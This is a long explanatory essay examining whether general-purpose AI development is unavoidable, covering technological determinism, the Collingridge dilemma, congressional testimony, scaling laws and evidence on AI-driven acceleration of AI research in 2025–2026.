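# Is the development of general-purpose AI unavoidable, and is regulation worth its cost in productivity?

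## What does it mean to call AI development unavoidable or uncontrolled?

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, debugging a program, summarising a contract or describing a photograph. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT are familiar examples. A chess program or a spam filter is not general-purpose, because it was built for one job. Developers train a general-purpose model instead of writing out the rules it follows. They run very large amounts of text, images or other data through it, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model when it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch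 costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Part of that money buys compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the set changes quickly as better models appear. Regulation means rules with the force of law. A law might require developers to test a model before release, report accidents or obtain a licence, or it might ban some kind of system altogether. Companies' own safety promises do not count as regulation, although most risk management in the industry was still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues reviewed it.

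Many people in business and politics believe that more capable general-purpose AI will arrive whatever anyone decides. That belief easily leads to the view that rules are useless and that a country adopting them gives up income for nothing. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what "unavoidable" means.

### Four claims in one word

General-purpose AI already exists, so the argument is about far more capable successors. People often call these artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a machine that matches or surpasses human intelligence across many different tasks. Someone who calls AGI unavoidable may mean any of the following:

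- Someone will build it eventually.
- Someone will build it soon, whatever governments do.
- Nobody can set the speed of its development.
- Nobody can set its direction, that is, which abilities developers pursue, with what safeguards, and what people then use them for.

The claim that AGI will be developed eventually has little bearing on most proposals for regulation, because it could still be true if a law delayed AGI by fifteen years or changed the safeguards that came with it. Anyone who wants to show that regulation is futile must establish at least one of the other three claims.

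An old machine shows how far the claims can come apart. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculating engine in the 1820s, and builders finished most of it by 1991. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, offers this as a case of the rule that if something is doable, somebody will eventually do it, and adds that workshops of Babbage's own day could probably have made the parts to the precision required. So "eventually" was true of the engine and "soon" was wrong by well over a century. The speed was open too: a patron with enough money and patience might have had a working engine in Babbage's lifetime. As for direction, automatic calculation did arrive in the meantime, but by way of electronics, and the engine of 1991 was a museum piece. (That shows the direction was open. It doesn't show that anybody chose it, which would be a stronger result.)

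One objection to the comparison with Babbage is that nobody was racing him, whereas several companies and at least two great powers are racing to build AI. This may well be right, but it is a claim about competition, and calling AI development "unavoidable" is not evidence for it.

"Uncontrolled" is ambiguous in a different way, because it can describe either the process of development or an AI system. The process is uncontrolled if nobody steers it and firms, laboratories, investors and ministries each act for their own reasons. For systems, Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Either can happen without the other. A government could run a single AI project, set its budget and timetable, and still build a system that escapes its operators. Companies competing without any coordination could,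 with luck, build only systems that obey their operators. Whether AI development is unavoidable is a question about the process, and systems that escape control are relevant to it as one of the harms that might justify steering development.

Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy at Georgia Tech and elsewhere for four decades, doubts that AI development is a single process that can be steered. Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* reports that he sees AI as a collection of applications, many of which are already regulated, for example by copyright law for the scraping of training data and by the US Food and Drug Administration for medical uses. In his view, society decides how far AI goes in each field separately, so it is confused either to aim at "stopping AI" or to despair that it can't be stopped.

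Mueller's point is a useful correction about uses of AI, but it works less well for frontier models. The same model that writes a hospital's software can also help somebody write malware, and developers decide to train it before either use, outside the remit of either regulator. Mueller also relies on outdated claims about what AI cannot do, such as solve complex problems. Bengio and colleagues had already reported gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Mueller's legal argument still holds without those claims.

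### Technological determinism, hard and soft

The idea that AI development is unavoidable draws on technological determinism, the much older view that technology develops by its own logic and society mainly adapts to it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes a "hard" form of this view from a "soft" one. In the hard form, technology's internal logic dictates social change. In the soft form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum still matters more. The hard form would imply all four claims, while the soft form implies only that steering technology takes effort and often fails.

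Hardly anyone defends the hard form by name. In a 2015 article, the political scientist Allan Dafoe observed that "technological determinism" is mostly a label critics use to dismiss an opponent, and proposed military and economic competition as a mechanism that could make the idea credible. Societies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves around them. Those whose choices bring wealth or military strength expand, or their neighbours copy them. A society that declines the same technologies loses ground, and eventually adopts them or falls under the influence of one that did. At a large enough scale, history then looks as though technology dictated the result, even though people made choices at every step. Dafoe therefore thinks that determinists and their opponents can both be right, depending on the scale at which they look.

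This argument is much better than an appeal to technology's inner logic, and its conditions can be checked. Selection is only as strong as the competition, so it weakens where rivals can agree on limits and verify them. It also takes time, so it gives little evidence about whether a delay of three or five years would ruin anyone. And it favours technologies that help their owners, so it does not favour one that harms its owner more than the owner's rivals, which is what some people fear from AGI.

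The historian Alex Roland denies that technologies are inevitable even in war, where the selection Dafoe describes should be strongest. As Jedlička recounts it, Roland compares a technology to an open door: invention opens the door, and people decide whether to go through. People therefore act both when they invent a technology and when they adopt it. Jedlička adds that those who want a technology may pay others to invent it, as US defence money did for the early internet. The comparison is right about each decision taken singly, but it understates the pressure people feel to adopt a technology once their neighbours have done so.

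### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim that "someone will build it eventually" its most careful form in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture holds that humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that scientific and technological effort does not "effectively cease". Bostrom reasons that even if funders neglect one line of research, general progress in instruments and understanding continues. In time, either another route leads to the same capability or the neglected route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

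According to Bostrom, the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though science continues. A permanent and effective ban would produce this second outcome, so the conjecture implies that no such ban will hold forever. Someone who expects science itself to stop can accept the conjecture but deny that its condition will be met.

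The conjecture concerns abilities rather than particular devices. Sandberg notes that in a universe of finite resources there must be even fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build, but he considers this uninteresting because what matters is whether a civilisation can get the ability when some group in it wants to. In his account, the conjecture can hold without technology driving its own development. It is enough that development is spread across many people, which makes it hard to redirect deliberately, and that any large population contains a few people who will try what the rest avoid.

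As evidence, Sandberg cites helicopters, which Leonardo da Vinci imagined centuries before anyone flew one, and gene therapy, whose uses J. B. S. Haldane foresaw in 1923. Such lists are biased because people remember the old ideas that came true. Still, it is plausible that general-purpose AI will eventually be developed, and disputing this would make little difference to questions about regulation.

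The conjecture leaves much open. Bostrom says that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and cultures, on individual choices and on chance, and that having a capability does not mean using it. He allows that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or not at all. Sandberg goes further and treats the danger of some future technologies as a good reason to try to stop the conjecture from coming true. Where that fails, he would speed up protective technologies and delay risky ones to change the order in which they arrive. Both writers take the conjecture seriously, and both leave room for people to deliberately influence when technologies arrive and how they are used.

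### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if people can steer a technology, they still have to choose when to do it. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, argued in 1980 that there is no good time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies his argument to AI, quoting his famous statement that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is plain, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". Regulators lack knowledge early on because most of a technology's effects appear only once it is widely used. By then they lack power, because companies have invested in it, workers have learned it, and other systems depend on it.

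Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly, so waiting for firm data leaves society exposed. They add that acting early can also entrench a bad rule, because people come to defend it and form habits around it, as they do with a bad technology. With generative AI, which produces text and images, the problem of acting too late seems to have arisen quickly. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research finding that the rollout moved faster than policy and that many risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

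Collingridge responded to his dilemma by recommending that we keep technologies flexible and decisions decentralised, move in small steps, and limit the damage from errors so that we can learn from them. He did not think control was hopeless, though people sometimes treat the dilemma as proof that it is. Control can be "expensive" without being impossible. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) gives the example of smartphones, which seemed a fixed fact of life for about fifteen years, until data on harm to teenagers' mental health led school districts across the United States to ban them. The phones still exist, but the schools changed where and when children use them. The example supports only the claim that people can change a technology's direction.

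Different AI systems are also at different points on Collingridge's timeline. A chatbot that millions of office workers use every day is a late-stage technology, and removing it would disrupt their work. A frontier model that nobody has trained yet is at the early stage, so a rule about how to train it would not take away a tool anyone already uses. Regulators still face the knowledge problem in full, but each new generation of models gives them back some of the freedom they lost as the previous one came into wide use.

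### Who says that AI is inevitable

The claim that AI is inevitable came up in the US Senate while legislators were first working out what to do about AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which produced about fifteen hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages of the testimony by theme, and three themes came up repeatedly: that AI promises tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American AI carries American values. The technology industry supplied the largest group of witnesses, ten of sixteen according to the paper's findings, although its method section gives a total of 21.

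William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the published algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush.

These statements are about different things. Dally's genie is software that has already been published, and accepting his point gives no information about how fast future frontier models will develop. Blumenthal was making a forecast about politics, and as chair of the subcommittee responsible for the subject, he was better placed than most to influence the outcome. Leach also interprets testimony by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as implying that AI is inevitable. Altman contrasted releasing AI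 gradually with building it in secret and releasing it to the world all at once. Leach objects that this leaves out a third option, which is not to build it. That objection is fair, though Altman never explicitly said that AI was inevitable.

Leach finds a contradiction in the industry's case. Witnesses described AI as unstoppable, but also said that anything beyond light regulation would stall it. These claims are consistent only if the first means that AI will be developed somewhere and the second means that American companies could easily lose their lead. Read that way, the argument depends entirely on foreign competition. The study has limits as evidence, because Leach is openly critical of the industry and uses representative quotations without counting how often each theme occurred. The witnesses were also not unanimous. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the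 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

Company leaders have also made the claim outside Congress. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published a 38-page essay on the risks of AI. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) quotes its description of the moment as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Amodei also described a trap, in which AI is such a "glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very difficult to restrain it at all. Quartz concluded from this that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down, and remarked that the warning came from "a podium built out of venture capital". But in the same essay Amodei calls for transparency laws and for withholding help from the AI industries of authoritarian states.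 He evidently thinks that governments can influence the direction of AI, and to some extent who gets it when, so "inevitable" in his essay means little more than that advanced AI will arrive.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides participants in the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it, and then divides each camp into strong and weak. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, consider the transformation certain, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, consider it likely. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but fit different curves to the data. Strong skeptics think long-range forecasts mean little, or at least deserve much less attention than short-term ones.

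Both sides have made forecasts that proved wrong. In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005, Theodore Modis, a leading sceptic, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72%; in the United States it is now around 92%.

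Fisher and Severini mainly argue that the burden of proof is on those who call AGI inevitable. They must be certain that machines can be intelligent, that we could recognise this intelligence, that the historical process will stay much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. AI has become far more capable since the two wrote, but this supports the claim that AGI is likely more than the claim that it is certain, because good results cannot rule out a political decision to stop.

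Other critics focus on what such talk leaves out. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett finds that both present AGI as the next stage of human history and imply that the author's company is indispensable to it, without ever presenting that company as a business. Futures with a different pace or different institutions in charge "simply do not appear". Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett concedes that a close reading cannot show whether readers were persuaded. Leach argues more bluntly that ever larger general-purpose models are the result of choices by powerful people at a small number of companies. Eisikovits adds that these companies have a motive, since they make their living from the technology's adoption.

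People with a financial interest in AI can still be right about it, and people with no product to sell say similar things. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, one from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on present harms such as discrimination. The paper concludes that all three treat the course of AI as predetermined. But its own evidence suggests that the two institutes are predicting only what will happen if nobody intervenes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for an "off switch" and a halt to development, and the Distributed AI Research Institute wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Neither demand would make sense if they believed that nothing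 could be done.

### Can the belief make itself true?

A belief can help make itself true. The textbook case, which Jedlička applies to AI, is a bank run, in which depositors who expect a sound bank to fail all withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, began as an observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel. The semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its planning, and Moore came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses this example to argue that AGI forecasts work the same way, because optimistic ones attract money and talent, which may speed up development.

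Fisher and Severini similarly argue that anyone who believes AGI is certain to come has a strong reason to get there first. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was. Governments can also act on the belief that AI is inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and took this as a reason for the state to lead. Bareis and Katzenbach describe the result as a lock-in, because a government that has invested in AI and made promises about it needs returns and has to deliver.

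Expectations can affect when a breakthrough happens and who makes it by shifting money and people, but they cannot make an impossible machine possible. Economists whom Fisher and Severini discuss count the end of Moore's Law itself as a sign that technical progress has slowed. Both Jedlička and the forecasting study note that people who expect a disruptive technology may also organise against it or regulate it, so a widely publicised prediction of AGI could help delay it.

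If belief is part of the cause, the fact that everyone is racing is weak evidence that the race had to happen. To end it, several companies and at least two governments would have to change their belief about AGI at roughly the same time, and each would need some way of knowing that the others had. A participant that changed its mind alone would be like a depositor who correctly judges a bank to be sound, leaves the money in, and loses it when the others run.

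## Does AI research speed up because it runs on computers?

Competition is one reason people give for thinking that nobody can set the pace of AI. Another reason, which would apply even to a single company with no rivals, is that AI research seems to speed itself up. On this argument, AI experiments run in software, so they need no laboratory, factory or clinical trial. More compute and data reliably produce better models, which help with the next round of research and earn money that pays for more compute. Each round should therefore come sooner than the last, while legislatures work no faster than before.

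In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the speed of AI progress with the speed of legislation. Within four years, AI models went from barely managing one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act at all. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also describes governance and measurement as struggling to keep pace. Amodei concludes that governments should act sooner and proposes compulsory testing of frontier models, though someone less hopeful could use the same facts to argue that no law will ever catch up.

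### Experiments without a laboratory

According to Amodei, a typical drug candidate takes seven or eight years to get through the US or European medicines regulator. A researcher with an idea for training language models more efficiently can change some code in the morning, train a small model, and perhaps have a result the next day, without waiting for patients to recover or factories to retool. The argument is right on this point, and few other technologies share this advantage.

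But AI research still needs experiments, and time in the data centres that run them is expensive. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous series of comments on the forum LessWrong, outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. Small runs are much faster, but their results may not apply to larger models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, looked at the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The model has 124 million parameters (the adjustable connection strengths inside a model) and trains on eight chips. METR warned that what helps at that size may differ from what matters above 100 billion parameters. It also pointed out that the contest's record contains only the ideas that worked, so it doesn't show how many failed for each success.

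*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports a related result, that the savings from algorithms introduced between 2012 and 2023 grow as models use more compute. So an idea that looks useless in a test with little compute may be valuable in a larger one, and a researcher can't always find out without running the larger test.

### What more compute and data buy

The claim that more compute and data reliably give better models rests on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to measurements that predict how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow. This error is called "loss", or "log-perplexity". *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 10 percent,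 its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, or about 2.3. At 50 percent, the loss would be about 0.7. The model's loss on a test text is the average over every token in the text, and lower is better.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

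L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a and B/D^b are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data, respectively. The researchers fitted E and the constants A, B, a and b to their experimental results, and estimated E at 1.69, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

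A second formula gives the bill for a training run:

C = 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and the other four are used to work out how to adjust the parameter. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The loss formula predicts a total loss of about 1.94 for this model, including about 0.08 from its limited size and 0.16 from its limited data.

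A developer with a fixed compute budget C must split it between a larger model and more data. If the developer splits it well, the reducible loss (L minus E, the part that training can remove) falls as a power of C. Suppose that power is -0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11 percent. Another tenfold increase removes about 11 percent of what is left. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million times the compute.

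The exponent 0.05 is close to what Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, although they did not treat E separately. Hoffmann's constants imply an exponent of about 0.15. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the reducible loss, and about ninety times the compute halves it. The difference greatly affects how much developers would have to spend on chips to reach a given loss. With either exponent, more compute reliably lowers the loss, but each additional dollar lowers it by less, and nothing in the formula makes progress speed up by itself.

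Scaling laws predict a model's loss, and a small fall in loss can come with a large gain in what the model can do or with no noticeable gain. Amodei nevertheless writes that these laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

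The formula also covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems or giving useful answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out this second stage. The second stage can matter more than size. GPT-5 set a new state of the art with less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI put its limited compute into this stage, called post-training, because it still used a small part of the total and was yielding huge returns.

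### Compute, data and algorithmic efficiency

Three things have been growing together, and it is easy to credit one with the work of another.

The first is compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites research finding that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or roughly quadrupled each year. Epoch AI found that the training compute of the best models had more recently grown more slowly than expected because of the shift to post-training, and predicted that later GPT models would use more again.

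Hoffmann's team found that the best way to use more training compute is to increase parameters and training tokens in about equal proportion. As a rough guide, if compute grows fourfold a year, the number of training tokens would need to double each year.

Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months. Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year, which would halve the compute needed every six months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold a year, using the prices of open models and adjusting for cheaper hardware. Efficiency has also improved in image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in language models* mentions earlier work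 in which modern methods matched AlexNet, a 2012 system, with 44 times less compute. The pace may have risen since those estimates. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year.

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, a developer's "effective compute" grows about twelvefold. With the exponent of 0.05, that would remove about 12 percent of the reducible loss each year. But multiplying the two rates assumes they are independent, and they aren't entirely. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson supposes that mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token, saves about a tenth of the compute in a small run but makes a very large run four times as efficient. Some of the efficiency gain that seems to come from better algorithms would then be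 a result of having more compute.

### From revenue to more compute

Better models have earned a lot of money. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold when he wrote in 2026. He calls this a flywheel because more revenue pays for more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached 65 billion dollars by July 2026, up from 47 billion in May, and OpenAI's was over 40 billion in August, according to Financial Times figures in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026).

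Todd's own breakdown makes the acceleration look less dramatic. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the total's growth rate would have risen even if neither company's had. Todd treats the crucial question as whether Anthropic can keep growing at its old rate once it makes up most of the market.

The headline of the Financial Times story suggests another weakness in the argument. Customers may not pay for the best model if a cheaper one does the job, so a better model might not earn enough to cover the cost of its compute. Investors can cover the shortfall for a while, as long as they expect returns later.

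### The feedback from AI doing AI research

The argument so far could apply to any profitable industry with a learning curve, but AI differs in that it can do some of the work of improving itself. Suppose AI systems take over all AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would find still better algorithms, but meanwhile the easy discoveries would run out.

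Forecasters express the balance between these two effects with a number, r. It counts how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research anyone has done so far) doubles once. If r is 2, one doubling of cumulative effort makes algorithms four times as efficient. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last one, but the AI workforce now gets four times as much done, so it takes half as long. If r is 0.5, the workforce gets only 1.4 times as much done and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the later ones go as follows:

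| Doubling of cumulative research | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 12 months | 1.5 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, though models still improve. If r is 2, the calculation gives infinitely many doublings within 24 months. That can't happen, so some other limit would have to take effect before then, but the result helps explain why people use the phrase "intelligence explosion".

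Nobody has a good measurement of r. Davidson describes the common method, which divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. This method probably overestimates r for a world in which chips stay fixed, because companies have been buying more compute all along and some algorithms work better with more compute.

Davidson's example uses made-up figures. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods look a little more than three times as efficient. But if the company tried the new methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months,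 and compute doesn't grow much in that time. He may well be right, but he is guessing about what companies do internally, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

### Is experiment compute the bottleneck?

AI research needs chips to test ideas as well as researchers to come up with them. A team that thinks ten times as fast must still wait for its experiments to finish running, a delay that the simple version of the feedback loop leaves out.

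How much this matters depends on how well fast thinking can substitute for chips. One common assumption (economists call it Cobb–Douglas) is that labour and experiment compute matter equally and can partly replace each other, so research output grows with the square root of each. Quadrupling labour with the same chips then doubles the speed of research. On this assumption, the loop accelerates with a fixed stock of chips only if r exceeds 2, rather than 1. Gan's economic model of an AI company uses the same square root for compute, so quadrupling research compute also doubles the speed of research.

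Cotra (2026) works at METR but wrote *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* in a personal capacity. She starts by assuming that AI has made capabilities at one company improve twice as fast. Some of that improvement comes from more training compute, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Because experiments also need chips, researchers' labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. The easier ideas are found first, so keeping up the new pace takes a growing boost. She therefore estimates that the speed-up is now perhaps tenfold, as if researchers lived through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

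If Cotra is right, the compute bottleneck limits the gain from a tenfold speed-up in labour to a doubling of progress, but does not eliminate it. The loop stops only if the bottleneck is strict, meaning that no amount of faster thinking can make up for an experiment that has not run.

There is a similar dispute about how much coding agents speed up research. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues from standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of a researcher there, and notes that others at METR disagree. One commenter on the post observes that if half of the work had been something other than coding, and that half is a strict bottleneck, even instant code could at most double output. Another describes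 testing more product ideas than before while finding good ones about as often.

AI can also ease the bottleneck by finding more efficient training methods, which reduce the compute many experiments need, and by helping researchers waste fewer experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Anthropic's model Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice held up against the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This suggests that AI can help decide which experiments to run as well as write the code for them. But some ideas can only be proven at full scale, where each test takes months. On balance, a partial bottleneck looks nearly certain, though a strict one looks unlikely.

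### The evidence of 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index of how much AI research and development is done by AI. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, explains that "led" means doing most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator on over 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully on its own.

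To build the index, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. Claude is not an ideal judge of its own contribution. Even if the 26 percent figure is right, it measures who does the work, and progress may not have sped up in proportion.

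METR tried to measure the speed directly by having staff work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they reviewed internal data and interviewed employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. With models from all developers included, scores had risen 1.4 times as fast as before.

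Outsiders can't check the guess about AI's share, which is the part that bears on the feedback loop. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. The index also covers well-specified tasks, on which AI tends to look most capable. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI agents' code that had passed automatic tests.

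nostalgebraist (2024) suggests a rival explanation, that Anthropic's doubling might just be the result of a change in training methods that OpenAI had made a year earlier. The argument appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous blogger opened in 2024 and was still adding to after METR's report. OpenAI's models had a very similar speed-up, roughly a doubling, in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused that speed-up. If AI were speeding up research in general, one might expect the frontier to have accelerated twice. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits this explanation fairly well. In April it found an acceleration on three of four measures, and a trend for reasoning models two to three times as steep as for other models. Those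 three measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

In November, OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued that developers should use this measure to compare their progress and agree on safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own code, kept out of the training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 14 percent a year after it.

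This is surprising, because under the scaling law steady growth in compute should make loss fall more and more slowly. Either compute grew faster, methods improved, or OpenAI fixed something that had been holding it back. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training FLOP on the x-axis, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The commentator gw thinks the last explanation is the strongest. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the break as two years of research arriving at once. *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that the record shows little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. So the figure of seven compares a recovery with a slump, and would have been smaller if OpenAI's pretraining had gone well in 2024. The same blog reports that the philosopher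 Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Its author doubts this, though OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

Loss and capability have also diverged. Two indices that combine many benchmarks do not have the break that OpenAI's loss has, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer output. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found a gap in the other direction. Among open-weight models (those whose parameters the developer publishes), capability at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as the open-weight frontier, so a good part of progress does not appear in the loss.

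AI development very likely sped up in 2025 and 2026, and AI's own contribution is likely part of the reason. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But one doubling of speed could happen with r above or below 1. To tell which it is, we would want to know whether progress keeps accelerating after a change such as reasoning training stops producing gains, and a year of data is too little to show that.

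### Scarce inputs and slow adoption

The loop also needs things that software can't supply, such as text written by people. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Developers can partly make up for a shortage with text written by AI models and with problems whose answers a computer can check. Such problems are plentiful in mathematics and programming, but much scarcer in fields like law or management.

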